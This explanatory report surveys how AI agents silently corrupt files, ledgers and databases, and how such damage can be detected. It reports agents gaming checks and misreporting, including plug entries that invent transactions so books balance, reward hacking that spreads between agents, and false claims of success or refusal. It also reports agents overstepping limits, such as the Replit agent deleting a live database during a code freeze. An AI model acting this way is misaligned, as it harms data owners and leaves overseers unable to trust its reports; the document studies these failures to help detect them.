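*The Last Mile Is the File* (Wu and Wu, 2026) tested for such damage with OfficeEditBench, a set of 170 tasks on Excel, PowerPoint and Word files. It ran three agent products: WorkBuddy, Doubao and OpenAI's Codex, whose records label the model as GPT-6 Sol. An automatic checker passed a result only if the agent had made every required change and left all protected content unchanged.

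| Tasks | WorkBuddy | Doubao | Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 43 of 50 | 29 of 50 | 42 of 50 |
| Medium | 37 of 70 | 35 of 70 | 44 of 70 |
| Hard | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 |

On the hard tasks, which each involve a spreadsheet, a presentation and a document, the products delivered valid files 92% to 100% of the time. A check that the files exist and open would have passed nearly all of them.

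Damage to protected content cannot be the only cause of the zero pass rates on the hard tasks, because no result on those tasks met all the requirements for the requested changes. One failed check out of many was enough to fail a task, and nobody had systematically compared the checker's results with human judgment. In one medium task, Codex put the exact approved value, 20.075477 million, into a chart, and the checker rejected it because the reference answer was rounded to 20.0755. The tasks also share source material, and the products did not all run under the same conditions. The pass rates are therefore weak evidence of how often office agents fail or which product is best.

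Inspecting particular files gives firmer evidence. Codex made the requested change correctly in all 50 easy tasks, but in each of its eight failures, Wu and Wu found that a hidden worksheet had become visible as a side effect. That may be harmless, or it may show a client something the owner meant to hide.

In another task, WorkBuddy delivered a workbook with correct current values, but one cell no longer updated when the source data changed. WorkBuddy's operator found that the agent had replaced the formula for an average with a fixed number. No one could have found the error by comparing the displayed numbers at delivery. If an agent did the same to the shop's average order value, the figure would become wrong after the next day's orders.

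A third task was to enter a new payment deadline, 30 days after acceptance. WorkBuddy entered it but dropped an existing condition that the invoice had to comply with the rules. The new sentence read well, so someone would have had to compare it with the old version to notice the omission.

Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) did more to validate their checker in *DocOps*. A person reviewed 128 of its verdicts and agreed with 122. The researchers also introduced 180 errors into correct files, and the checker caught 174. Their benchmark has 210 tasks on Excel, Word, PowerPoint and PDF files that they built for it, so its failure rates may differ from those in real offices.

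The best combination, GPT-5.5 running in Codex with written guidance for each file type, completed 67.1% of the tasks. Without the guidance, it completed 64.8%. With a fixed set of document tools in place of Codex, the model completed only 13.8%. These differences support Microsoft's point that the software around a model matters a great deal, and suggest that general programming access helps more than a narrow set of tools.

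Pass rates fell most for spreadsheets as jobs became more complex. Averaged over all the models and tool sets, Excel had the highest pass rate of the four file types on single edits, but on longer jobs within one file its rate was only 5.8%, compared with 23.3% for PDFs. Jiang and colleagues attribute the difference to how closely the parts of a file depend on each other. Moving a PDF page seldom affects other pages, while moving a spreadsheet column can break formulas on several sheets.

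Agents failed most often because they accepted a plausible-looking result without testing whether it worked, such as a column of numbers where the task required formulas. They often reopened the file to check for errors, but looked for the wrong things. Agents also destroyed structure while making local changes, for example by turning a native table into something that only looked like one.

### What bounded edits can and cannot protect

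Yang tested bounded edits in a tool for revising scientific papers. The model selects a range of up to 40 lines and supplies replacement text. A program makes the change, confirms that the paper still compiles, and checks each citation and number against lists taken from the paper's sources and experiment log. If any check fails, the program keeps the last good version.

In the main comparison, rewriting changed the number of layers from 12 to 16 in all 192 repairs, and bounded editing did so in none. A script did the rewriting and changed the number on purpose, so the difference doesn't measure how often models make such errors. A second test, in which a model proposed the edits, is more informative.

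The model, Qwen3.7-Plus, had one attempt at each of the 192 repairs. The program accepted 144 of its edits, and the sentence about the 12 layers kept its original wording in 136 of them. Eight repairs of a fault in that sentence failed, which would explain the other eight cases, so the edits probably did not damage any text outside their range.

All 48 rejected edits failed because the model tried to delete a line by replacing it with nothing, and the program required at least one line of replacement text. Once the instructions explained how to disable a line instead, the program accepted every edit. Another model, Kimi K2.6, still had 12.5% of its edits rejected, nearly all for a different kind of fault. These results come from short sample papers and one attempt per repair, and Yang works for the company that sells the tool.

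An edit confined to a set range of text can still be wrong. In one case, Qwen3.7-Plus replaced an invented citation with a real one from the same paper's bibliography. The paper compiled and the citation was on the approved list, but the source belonged to a different claim and did not support the sentence that now cited it.

The protection also depends on the tool using bounded edits. When Yang's product rejects an edit, it rewrites the whole section so that the job can finish, which again puts at risk every line the edit would have left alone. Before the change to the instructions, a quarter of the test repairs would have triggered this rewrite.

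## Invented records, false reports and late discovery

When a check rejects an agent's work, the agent can find and fix the mistake, or it can change something else until the check passes. The second option is often quicker, but it can leave the data worse than before, because it adds a false record and removes the only sign that something was wrong.

### How a check can cause corruption

Suppose the shop's manager asks an agent to close the books for March. The agent records the month's sales, refunds and fees in a ledger, and the ledger's total has to equal the change in the shop's bank balance. Accountants call this comparison a reconciliation. The ledger's entries add up to $62,090, but the bank balance rose by only $61,840 because the agent failed to record a $250 refund.

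Let *L* be the ledger's total and *B* the bank's figure. The check passes when *L* = *B*, so the agent can always pass it by adding one entry of

*x* = *B* − *L*

Here *x* is −$250, and the agent might label it "bank fees". Accountants call such an entry a plug. The formula works for a gap of any size or cause, so the agent can pass the check without knowing what went wrong.

Before the plug, the ledger had one error and a failed check that pointed to it. Afterward it has two errors, a missing refund and a fee that the bank never charged, and the check passes. If someone finds the refund in June and records it without removing the fee, the March ledger will be $250 too low and the reconciliation will fail.

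A careful bookkeeper would stop and report the $250 gap. But an agent told to keep working until the books balance would seem to fail if it reported the gap and to succeed if it closed the gap with a made-up entry.

### Invented transactions in AccountingBench

Penrose, a team of AI researchers, saw models do this in AccountingBench, a 2025 test built on a year of financial data from a real software company. Models closed the company's books month by month, and Penrose compared their balances with those of a human accountant. After the first month, the strongest models were typically within 1% of the accountant, according to Public Accountant's *The experiment that suggests AI accountants won’t replace you (yet)* (2025). Their later balances were off by more than 15%, or about half a million dollars.

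The models nevertheless kept passing the reconciliation checks. Readers on frontpage, a mirror of the discussion site Hacker News, quoted Penrose's explanation that a model could invent transactions or bring in unrelated ones to make the totals agree. Penrose had explicitly told the models not to do this. The models could write and run their own Python programs, so poor arithmetic is unlikely to be the main reason.

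The growth of the error from 1% to 15% fits the way bookkeeping works. Each month starts from the previous month's closing balances, so a false entry in January is still in the books in December. Public Accountant also reports that models sometimes recorded transactions before they understood the source data and then had trouble correcting them. A check at the end of each month should have limited the damage to that month, but the models could pass it with false entries and move on with the errors still in place.

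AccountingBench covers one company, and the models it tested are now well over a year old, so the 15% is a poor guide to current models. One commenter in the same discussion pointed out that human bookkeepers also often create plug entries just to make accounts agree. But a person usually knows which entry is the plug and can be asked about it later, while an agent's next session may have no memory of it.

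### Books that balance and are still wrong

*APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on 160 tasks at 10 fictional companies, each frozen at the end of a month. The tasks include matching two sets of records, posting bills and calculating expenses that are due. Experts wrote an average of about 14 pass-or-fail criteria per task, and nine models attempted each task eight times.

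Claude Fable 5 did best, meeting 56.4% of the criteria. Models met all of a task's criteria much less often. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 solved 21.5% of the tasks at least once in eight attempts, the highest share of any model. No model solved more than 2.6% of the tasks on all eight attempts, and no model ever solved 93 of the 160 tasks.

One practice task shows how a reconciliation can pass without any invented entry. When a law firm pays a cost for a client and expects to be repaid, it should record the payment as an asset in a client advances account, not as an expense. The task was to compare a detailed list of these advances with the account's balance and look for payments recorded in the wrong account.

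Both figures were zero, so they matched. Muse Spark 1.1 reported that the records reconciled and the account needed no dollar adjustment. But the firm had recorded $23,500 of contract attorneys' fees as an expense when they belonged in the advances account, so both figures omitted that amount. Muse Spark had found the relevant bills but had not opened the document that authorized the firm to recover the fees. It treated the zero balance as evidence that nothing needed correcting. The model met 11 of the 24 criteria.

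Experts and a model then sorted 74 low-scoring attempts by the three best models according to what went wrong. None was a failure to use a tool. Between 59% and 79% of each model's failures were reasoning errors. In many of these, the model found the right documents and calculated the right intermediate figures, then applied the wrong rule. For example, Claude Fable 5 released $15,000 of restricted money because it mistook a program director's report for the donor's written permission. An entry like that has a valid account and a correct amount, so checking the totals would not reveal that the permission was missing.

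Better software around the model did not help much here. A harness (the program that runs a model and its tools) based on one from the finance company Ramp raised the average score by only 1.2 points, whereas the choice of tools made a difference of about 50 points on the office tasks of Jiang and colleagues. This is probably because the accounting models could already access and read the files, but misinterpreted them.

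These scores understate what the models could do in ordinary bookkeeping, because Benchek and colleagues selected tasks on which three earlier models had scored low, and the models could not ask questions when something was unclear. But the test is easier than AccountingBench in one respect, because an error in one task doesn't carry over to the next. The grader checks only the final answer, so researchers have to examine an agent's intermediate steps to count invented entries.

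### How often agents cheat to pass a check

Researchers use the term reward hacking for passing a check without doing the work it is meant to confirm. Examples include entering a plug, which is an unsupported figure that makes accounts balance, and changing a test so that faulty code passes.

Agents can cheat simply because their work must pass a check to be accepted. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with six models and about 20,000 agents. When Vaid told agents that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before seeing any teammate's work. Agents that rarely cheated alone did so 94% of the time after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. On a new problem with no shared history, 70% of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen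 none.

This could matter for shared records, because an invented entry that passes stays where later agents can read it. An agent that closes the shop's books for April will see March's "bank fees" and may take them as the normal way to deal with a gap. This is a guess, since Vaid did not test bookkeeping. Rejecting the bad entry might not be enough to stop later agents from copying it, because most agents in the experiments copied a cheat even when it was labeled as rejected.

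Models differ widely in how often they cheat. The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. It measures the share of runs in which an agent cheated to complete an ordinary task, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, lists three kinds of cheating: tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary. The rates for nine of the 20 models are below.

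| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Small gaps in the table could be due to chance, because the uncertainty ranges can be wide. The range for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. The gap between the top and bottom of the table is far too large to be chance. Some companies have improved quickly from one model to the next.

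In one scenario, an agent had to free space in a build cache, a store of files that several software teams share. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report. A check of free disk space would have passed, and the other team would have discovered the loss only when it next needed the file.

Even a low rate of cheating adds up when an agent does many tasks. If the shop gave GPT-6.2 Astra 250 comparable tasks a day, it should expect about two cheats a day. That figure is only an illustration, because real tasks may offer more or fewer chances to cheat than Gray Swan's scenarios. A low rate of cheating also doesn't protect against honest mistakes, such as the one made by the agent that merged the two Maria Garcias.

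Asking the agent afterward is an unreliable way to find out. The UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks, and all five broke the rules to reach a goal. When asked later whether they had cheated, the models called their behavior wrong less than half the time, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes its counts of cheating as lower bounds because the automated monitor that reviewed the runs may have missed some.

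### What happened at Replit

The best-known case of an agent damaging a live database involved three separate problems, which retellings often treat as one. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software companies, was building an application with an agent on Replit and posted publicly about the events as they happened.

The first problem was that the agent ran commands it had no permission to run and deleted a live database during a code freeze, a period when nobody is supposed to change anything. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) also notes this. By Lemkin's account, the database held records on more than 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies.

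Lemkin said the agent had also filled a database with 4,000 fictional people, despite repeated instructions not to make things up, and had covered up bugs with fake data and fake reports.

Third, the agent falsely claimed that a rollback (a return to an earlier saved state) was impossible. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote publicly that the deletion was unacceptable and should never have been possible. He also said that the company had backups, users could restore a whole project with one click, and Replit was starting to separate development databases from live ones.

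Only the invented people come close to silent corruption, because 4,000 well-formed rows of names look just like real data and would make the table look healthy in a row count. The claim about the rollback changed no data, but it was still dangerous because a user who believed it would have given up on recoverable data. That harm would be the same whether or not the agent lied deliberately. It may not have been a deliberate lie, since an agent can make a confident statement about a platform's backup feature without knowing anything about it.

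### 290 reports of damaged files

It is hard to judge what usually happens from one dramatic case. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, collected 290 public reports of agents misusing files between February 2024 and March 2026. Most were GitHub issues, which are complaints users file about a program. The rest came from social media, product forums, blogs and a government list of security flaws. The researchers labeled 100 reports by hand, had an agent label all 290 using the same definitions, and then reviewed its work.

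Of the 290 reports, 158 describe confirmed harm and 49 describe an attack shown to work. The other 83 describe weaknesses without a demonstrated effect, so the figures on harm come from the 207 reports in the first two groups. Each percentage excludes reports that lacked the relevant detail.

Overwriting was the most common kind of harm, at 44%, ahead of deletion at 39% and leaked secrets at 17%. In some cases the agent replaced working code with placeholders or emptied a file. In others it replaced real content with data it had generated, which is the closest parallel to a plug in accounting, an unsupported figure entered to make the books balance. An overwritten file still exists under its old name, so counting files will not reveal the change.

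In 68% of the reports, the agent carried on as if nothing had gone wrong. One agent stated that "No problems occurred" just after erasing a file. In another 21%, the agent recognized the harm and apologized. In the remaining 11%, the researchers classified the agent as actively lying, for example by presenting fake test results or made-up steps for recovering the data. A wrong report is therefore much more likely to come from an agent that hasn't noticed the damage than from one that is hiding it. Making agents more honest would do little on its own for the 68%, because an agent can't report damage it hasn't noticed.

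The agents often couldn't see what their commands had changed. A command may change files that its text doesn't mention, and its output may not mention them either. Zhong and colleagues therefore built YoloFS, a file system that shows agents the effects of their commands and holds changes for review.

In 83% of the reports, the user noticed the harm immediately, and in 10% only later. In one of the later cases, deleted code was hard to notice because the errors it had been causing also stopped. In the remaining 8% of reports, the affected user never found out, and security researchers reported the problem. These cases typically involved stolen passwords or keys.

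Noticing quickly did not always help. The loss was permanent in 40% of the reports, total in 23% and partial in 17%. Another 29% took substantial effort to repair, and only 31% were easy to repair. Recovery depended heavily on whether someone had a copy. Programmers could often return to a version they had saved in git, a tool that keeps the history of a project's files, but this did not help with work they had not yet saved there or with personal documents that had no backup.

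The researchers found the model at fault in 168 of the 290 reports and the harness in 218, with many reports in both groups. In 28 reports, the harness dropped an instruction from the agent's working text when it shortened a long session, and the agent then broke that instruction. An agent may therefore stop following a rule such as "never delete customer rows" partway through a job, even though no one withdrew it.

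### 547 safety failures on GitHub

Al Hasan and Biswas started with 16,586 GitHub issues about 13 coding models and tools. Three language models voted on which issues described a genuine safety failure, which left 789. Three people then read those and removed setup mistakes, feature requests and harmless bugs, leaving 547. In trials on 69 issues, two of these readers agreed almost perfectly with the third, the paper's first author.

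They scored each failure from 1 to 5:

| Score | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 5, critical | Immediate harm that nobody can reverse | Deleting 3,000 lines of working code |
| 4, high | Severe, but recoverable with a lot of manual work | Inventing a project history to hide errors |
| 3, medium | Silent degradation | Disabling security code so that tests pass |
| 2, low | Code that is harder to maintain | Rewriting code for no good reason |
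| 1, negligible | Trivial matters of style | No immediate effect on operation |

They rated 326 of the 547 failures (60%) as high or critical, and 170 (31%) involved data loss. More than 65% of the failures arose while the agent was fixing bugs or setting up and configuring software, which both require it to change things.

The scale ranks silent degradation in the middle, below visible harm that takes a lot of work to repair. A wrong value that nobody has noticed would probably get a 3 or lower on the day it was written, though the work needed to repair it may grow for months. The 326 severe cases are therefore mostly harm that had already become obvious.

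Individual cases show better than the totals how errors go unnoticed. One developer asked Claude Code to set up cloud services for a small test dataset. The agent chose a $375-a-month database meant for large companies and duplicated other services without warning the developer. Everything worked, and the developer discovered the mistake six months later, from a bill for $2,400 that should have been about $30.

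In another case, the developer told the agent to add new code without touching any existing code. The agent changed a configuration file anyway, and the system failed to start. When the developer objected, the agent replied that it had undone the change and that a comparison of the files showed no differences, but the change was still there. The agent had reported a false check result as well as a false success, and a reader could have discovered this only by running the comparison again.

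### Eight weeks in one system

Public reports seldom include how long a failure lasted or who found it. Wu's study recorded both for a single system, a personal assistant that has run continuously since March 2026. It carries out about 40 scheduled jobs, stores about 1,100 notes and sends summaries to its owner through messaging apps. Wu, who built and runs it, wrote a full analysis of each of 22 silent failures between early April and early June.

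The system had 4,286 unit tests, which each check one piece of code, and 827 checks on how its parts were set up. All of these kept passing through most of the failures. A person found about 70% of the failures by looking at the output.

In one case, a web request failed, and a bug saved the resulting error page in a file meant for news. A language model then read the file and wrote an industry analysis about a nonexistent crisis at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The system sent the analysis to its owner as a routine summary. Wu calls this kind of failure "fail-plausible" because the system turns an internal error into fluent, believable text. Four of the 22 failures were fail-plausible.

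The other 18 were more like ordinary software problems, such as a skipped deployment step or an error message that one program discarded before the next could read it. In one case, a program looked for a file in three places, but the file was in a fourth, and the program ran without it for five days. Its unit tests passed because they shared the program's wrong assumption. Whoever wrote them had put the test file where the program expected it.

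For months, 67 of the checks had tested nothing because they ran an empty command, which always succeeds. In response, Wu broke the system on purpose to see whether each safeguard would go off.

An audit of 15 of the failures found that the setup checks would have prevented none of them. After Wu added checks based on what went wrong, the checks could block 87% of these failures from recurring. This helps prevent repeated mistakes but offers little protection against new ones.

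The tests did poorly partly because of how Wu chose the cases. The study included a failure only if every automated indicator had stayed green for some period. This excluded any failure that a test caught at once, so the study can't show what share of all failures the tests caught. It is better evidence of who finds the failures that tests miss. Even for that purpose, the evidence is limited because the owner and an AI assistant classified the failures without an independent check, and not every failure changed stored data.

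The 70% also depends on the kind of system. A person reads this assistant's work and has a good chance of noticing a strange summary. But nobody reads the shop's 10,000 customer rows each morning. A customer was the first to see Maria Garcia's wrong orders, and only because the shop sent out statements.

### Damage that nobody reports

All three studies can include only damage that somebody noticed. Let *N* be the number of harmful changes of some kind, *d* the share that people discover and *r* the share of those that they report. The number of reports is then

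*R* = *N* × *d* × *r*

A study of public reports measures *R* but none of the other three numbers. For silent corruption, *d* is low almost by definition, so a small *R* may mean that the damage is rare or that people rarely find it.

The same problem distorts comparisons between kinds of damage. Suppose agents cause 100 deletions and 900 wrong values in a year, and people notice 90% of the deletions but only 5% of the wrong values. If they report everything they notice, a study will collect 90 deletions and 45 wrong values. Deletions would make up two thirds of the reports but only a tenth of the incidents.

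The finding that 83% of users noticed the harm immediately needs the same caution, because it covers only users whose cases became public. The 8% who never noticed are in the study only because security researchers found the problem for them, and no outside researcher is checking the shop's private customer table.

Time removes further cases. A wrong write made at time *t* with a detection delay of *D* can appear in a study that ends at time *T* only if

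*t* + *D* ≤ *T*

Zhong and colleagues' reports end in March 2026, so they would not include a bad write from that February that took 60 days to discover. Wu's study has a similar limit. The longest that a failure went undetected was 60 days, but the system had been running for only about three months when the last of the 22 failures was discovered, so the study could not have recorded a delay of a year. As Wu acknowledges, the study omits any failure that was still undetected.

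People may also be more willing to report spectacular damage than a small annoyance, which would raise the average severity. The share of serious cases clearly depends on where researchers look and what they include. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don’t do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 unverified reports of misbehaving agents from public posts. A language model labeled 79% of them negligible or minor and 3.4% severe, meaning irreversible or critical. The collection also includes milder behavior, such as flattery, so its scale and Al Hasan and Biswas's are not directly comparable.

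These studies also don't count the tasks that went well. The 547 failures are 3.3% of the GitHub issues that Al Hasan and Biswas collected, but people open issues mainly to complain or ask for something, so this percentage doesn't measure how often agents fail. Calculating a rate of silent corruption would require the number of jobs that agents did in the same period and the number of wrong changes still undiscovered in the results.

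## Finding damage by comparing states and testing rules

A company can search its data for damage that nobody has reported. If it kept a copy of the data from before the agent's work, it can list everything that changed and compare the list with what the agent was allowed to do. Without a copy, it can still test the current data against rules that correct data always satisfies.

### Listing every change

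A state diff is a list of every difference between the state before a task and the state after it. *Agent-Diff* (2026), a benchmark of business software tasks, writes it as

Δ*S* = Diff(*S*₀, *S*₁)

where *S*₀ is the state before the task and *S*₁ the state after it. The list covers every inserted, deleted and updated record in every table. For each task, the benchmark specifies the changes that should appear, giving the kind of change, the table, the field values and the expected number. Any other change fails the task, even if the agent did everything the user wanted.

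A company can do the same after a real job by subtracting the authorized writes from the diff and examining what remains, which is, by definition, collateral damage. For the shop's merge, the diff would show 400 deleted customer rows and a new customer number on each order that belonged to one of them. If the agent had also changed the spelling of a street name, which nobody authorized, the diff would show that too.

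Some differences between states are harmless. Khurdi (2026), in *No Task Fails Every Time*, built a state diff for tests on customer service and IT support software. It matches rows by their identifying number, so a row that only moves within the table doesn't count as changed. It also ignores timestamps, the only columns that differed when Khurdi replayed the same actions on fresh copies of the database. The list of ignored columns should be short, because the diff will miss any damage in them.

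The comparison also has to distinguish data types. In the automatic-reply case from *OfficePrism*, the agent reported success, but the stored state was wrong only in the type of one field. A program that converts everything to text before comparing would treat the word "false" and the logical value *false* as equal, though many programming languages treat the word as true.

The shop should save the second copy as soon as the agent finishes, because a diff taken three days after the merge would also include 6,000 new orders and thousands of recalculated credit limits.

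Khurdi's results show why the diff should cover the whole database. In one task, a change to a computer system needed a review board's approval, and the agent was supposed to stop and wait for it. Three of the models caused damage in a combined 20 runs. In 18 of them, the agent left the change's status alone but edited something else, such as its description or closing notes. The benchmark's original check looked only at the fields the goal mentioned, and it passed all 18. Across all seven models that caused damage on this task, the check passed 19 of 39 damaged runs, so the miss rate depends heavily on the model.

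The agent's own account was no substitute for comparing states. In 12 of 16 runs, Llama 3.3 70B made an unauthorized change but reported that it had refused. A reader of those 12 transcripts would have recorded safe refusals. Other models rarely made a change while reporting a refusal.

### What a state diff needs and what it misses

A state diff needs a written scope as well as the earlier copy. *Task Success Is Not Enough* lists what the scope must specify: which record the agent may edit, which fields may change, whether the agent may notify anyone, and whether a related record in another tool is part of the request. An instruction like "Merge duplicate customers" specifies very little of this.

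Whether the diff would catch the shop's 12 wrong merges depends on how the scope is worded. If the scope allows merging any two customers with the same name, all 400 merges are authorized and nothing remains to examine. If the scope also requires matching addresses, and the two customers in each wrongly merged pair had different addresses, those 12 merges would remain, along with correct merges of people who had moved. With 40 such correct merges, someone would need to examine 52 merges instead of 400.

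A state diff can't identify a wrong value in a field that the agent was allowed to change. If the manager asks for a corrected address and the agent enters the wrong one, the diff shows a change to an authorized field. Khurdi's program deliberately counts such a result as a failed task, not as damage. The business benchmark by Li and colleagues catches wrong values, but only because it includes the correct end state for every task.

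### Rules in rising order of strength

An invariant is a rule that correct data must always satisfy. Testing one doesn't require an earlier copy of the data, so it also works on old data. Stronger rules check each value against more of the other data, or against records outside the company, so a wrong value is less likely to pass.

| Rule | Example | The 12 wrong merges |
|---|---|---|
| Format and range | Every email is well formed and no amount is negative | Pass |
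| Links between tables | Every order points to an existing customer | Pass |
| Conservation | A merge leaves total sales unchanged | Pass |
| Outside source, totals only | Total sales match the payment company's total | Pass |
| Outside source, order by order | All of a customer's orders have matching payment details | Fail, along with some correct merges |

Double-entry bookkeeping is the classic conservation rule. Each transaction appears as debits and credits of equal value, so over the whole ledger

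total debits = total credits

Comparing total debits with total credits reveals the error if an agent records a $1,250 transaction as $1,520 on one side only, but not if it records $1,520 on both sides or picks the wrong account.

A finer conservation rule would not help identify bad merges either. All 400 merges would pass a rule that each surviving account's sales must equal the sum of the two old accounts' sales, and all 400 would fail a rule that no customer's past sales may change. The order amounts contain no information about whether two rows describe the same person.

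A payment company's records can help find wrong merges if they show the card and billing address behind each order. In a correct merge, the orders from the two old accounts usually share a card or a billing address. Maria Garcia's wrongly merged account would show two cards with two billing addresses. This comparison would catch all 12 wrong merges if all 24 people had paid by card, but it would also flag customers who had moved and changed cards.

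Matching individual items also exposes entries invented to satisfy a check. The made-up $250 of "bank fees" in the shop's March books made the totals agree, but the bank statement has no such fee and includes a refund that the ledger lacks. The agent must not be able to edit the outside source, or it could make the two records agree by changing either one.

### Writing rules for a program to test

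Database researchers often write such rules as denial constraints. A denial constraint describes a combination of values that must never occur. *Disjunctive Databases for Representing Repairs* (2008) gives the general form:

∀*x*₁ … *x*ₙ ¬[*p*₁(*x*₁) ∧ … ∧ *p*ₙ(*x*ₙ) ∧ *φ*(*x*₁, …, *x*ₙ)]

Each *p* is a table, each *x* is a row in it, and *φ* is a set of comparisons between the rows. The formula means that no *n* rows may satisfy *φ* together. A simple case, with *n* = 2, is the rule that no two customers share a customer number. The version in *HoloDetect* (2019) also allows comparisons by similarity, so a rule can cover names that are nearly the same.

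A denial constraint with three rows could find some of the wrong merges. A customer who moves has orders sent to the old address and then to the new one. Two people sharing an account will often alternate. The shop could therefore forbid any three orders *a*, *b* and *c* where

- all three have the same customer number,
- *a* came before *b*, and *b* before *c*,
- *a* and *c* went to the same address, but *b* went to another.

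This rule would flag the two Maria Garcias once they had taken turns ordering. It would miss a pair if one person stopped ordering before the other began. It would also flag anyone who once sent a gift to a friend, so someone would have to check whether each flagged account actually contains an error.

A program can also search the data for rules. *Approximate Denial Constraints* (2020) points out that real databases often already contain errors, so a search that allows no exceptions will miss correct rules. It proposes accepting rules that the data almost satisfies. The 12 wrong accounts are 0.125% of the shop's 9,600, so a search that tolerated exceptions in 1% of accounts could still find the rule they break. Someone could then check the accounts that break it. If the damage were widespread, the search might instead learn the damaged pattern as normal.

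Deequ, a tool from Amazon, lets companies routinely test their data against rules. *Automating Large-Scale Data Quality Verification* (Schelter, Lange and colleagues, 2018) describes these tests as "unit tests" for data. A user might require that a column has no missing values, or that each viewing session starts before it ends. Deequ can also compare new data with its past measurements. In one example, it issues a warning if the number of new records is more than three standard deviations from the past average, and an error if it is more than four.

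Tests like this are better at detecting large failures than a few wrong rows. Another test in the example trains a model to predict a customer's country from the zip code and city, and requires 99% precision. If 12 customers out of 9,600 had the wrong country, the score would barely change.

### How many errors the tools find

The standard measures of a detector are precision, the share of flagged values that are really wrong, and recall, the share of wrong values that it flags. In *Detecting Data Errors*, Abedjan, Chu and colleagues (2016) measured both for a range of cleaning tools on five datasets with known errors. Used alone, the tools averaged 47% precision and 36% recall. The researchers adjusted the settings after comparing early results with the right answers, so these figures are close to the best the tools could do. No tool was best on every dataset, because the errors differed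 between datasets.

The dataset with errors most like an agent's silent ones came from biologists who recorded captures of small animals over about 20 years. It has 60,000 rows and 1,394 wrong values, about 0.1% of all values. Most of the wrong values were valid in form. Two popular tools for finding formatting problems caught 3% and 0.1% of the wrong values, and the methods that look for unusual values caught none.

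Denial constraints did much better. One required the first capture of a tagged animal to be marked as the original. This and a few similar rules caught 53% of the errors, but only 12% of the values they flagged were wrong. All the tools together found 802 errors, or 57%, but only 12.8% of the values they flagged were wrong, so someone would have had to check roughly 6,300 flagged values to confirm the errors.

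Whether that is worth doing depends on the cost *C* of checking one flagged value and the value *V* of finding one error. Abedjan and colleagues show that a tool pays for itself only if

precision > *C* / *V*

At 12.8% precision, it takes about eight checks to find one error. That is plausibly worthwhile for errors in credit limits, but probably not for misspelled street names.

Language models can now clean data, but they sometimes rely on remembered facts. Yang, Zhang and colleagues asked eight models to repair tables about hospitals, films and beers, then repeated the test with invented names (*Cleaning or Recalling*, 2026). DeepSeek-V4-Pro correctly repaired 91% of the wrong years for real films but only 18% after the renaming, though the table still contained the candidate years. A shop's customers are as unfamiliar to a model as invented films, so high scores on public datasets may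 not carry over to the shop's records.

A model that cleans data can also damage it. When a table listed a different director for a known film than the one the models had memorized, four commercial models replaced the table's name with the memorized one in 68% to 100% of cases with an ordinary prompt, and in 0% to 40% when told to rely on the table. It is therefore safer to have such a model flag suspicious values than change them.

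The answer keys that researchers use to score cleaning tools can also contain errors. In a dataset of medical articles, Yang and colleagues found dates and page numbers that a spreadsheet had converted. One cleaning program got credit for 461 repairs, but 434 of them only reproduced the answer key's date conversion.

### Gene names that turned into dates

Spreadsheet conversions have also damaged a large amount of published research. Excel converts some gene names to dates, changing SEPT2 to "2-Sep" and MARCH1 to "1-Mar". Researchers first described the problem in 2004, but damaged files kept accumulating, so later teams wrote programs to search for them.

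For *Gene name errors are widespread in the scientific literature*, Ziemann, Eren and El-Osta (2016) downloaded 35,175 Excel files attached to papers in 18 journals. Their program treated a column as a gene list if its first 20 rows contained at least five known gene names. It then searched the whole column for dates and for the kind of numbers Excel produces from gene codes. The researchers opened every flagged file to confirm the result.

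Abeysooriya, Soria and colleagues (2021), in *Gene name errors*, repeated the search on a larger set of papers with an improved program.

| | First search | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| Source | 18 journals, 2005–2015 | Genomics papers in an open archive, 2014–2020 |
| Papers with Excel gene lists | 3,597 | 11,117 |
| Papers with converted names | 704 (19.6%) | 3,436 (30.9%) |
| Files with converted names | 987 | 5,086 |

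The searches produced few false alarms, only 34 among the 3,470 papers flagged in the follow-up. A date in a list of gene names is almost always an error, so this damage is easy to recognize once someone knows what to look for. The animal data had no such obvious sign of damage.

The first search missed a common form of damage. Spreadsheets store a date as the number of days since the start of 1900, so a converted gene name can end up as a five-digit number. Abeysooriya and colleagues found such numbers in 340 of 2,160 affected files (15.7%). In 292 of the 340, the numbers stood for dates in March or September, which fits converted names of MARCH and SEPT genes.

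The five-digit numbers account for only part of the higher rate in the follow-up. Removing 15.7% of the affected papers would lower the rate from 30.9% to about 26%, still well above 19.6%. Much of the remaining gap probably comes from the different choice of journals. Both programs missed gene lists that ran across a row instead of down a column, so the true rates may be higher.

Despite publicity about the problem, the share of affected papers stayed close to 30% in every year from 2014 to 2020. *Gene Updater* (2022) cites a count of about 50 to 100 new papers with the error each month. Some of the damage could not be repaired even after it was found, because in 166 of the 987 files from the first search, nothing else in the file identified the genes.

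The shop could run a similar search after the customer's complaint about Maria Garcia's orders. It now knows what kind of mistake to look for, so it can use the saved copy to list every merged pair whose addresses and emails both differed. That would be much quicker than reviewing all 400 merges in full.

### Recomputing a balance sheet

An agent can also use a rule to correct its own work before it finishes. *FinBalance* (Tumpati, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tested this on synthetic accounting records. A model receives a company's opening balances and its invoices, bank statements and other documents for one period. It has to write the ledger entries and the final balance sheet, or report that the documents contradict each other.

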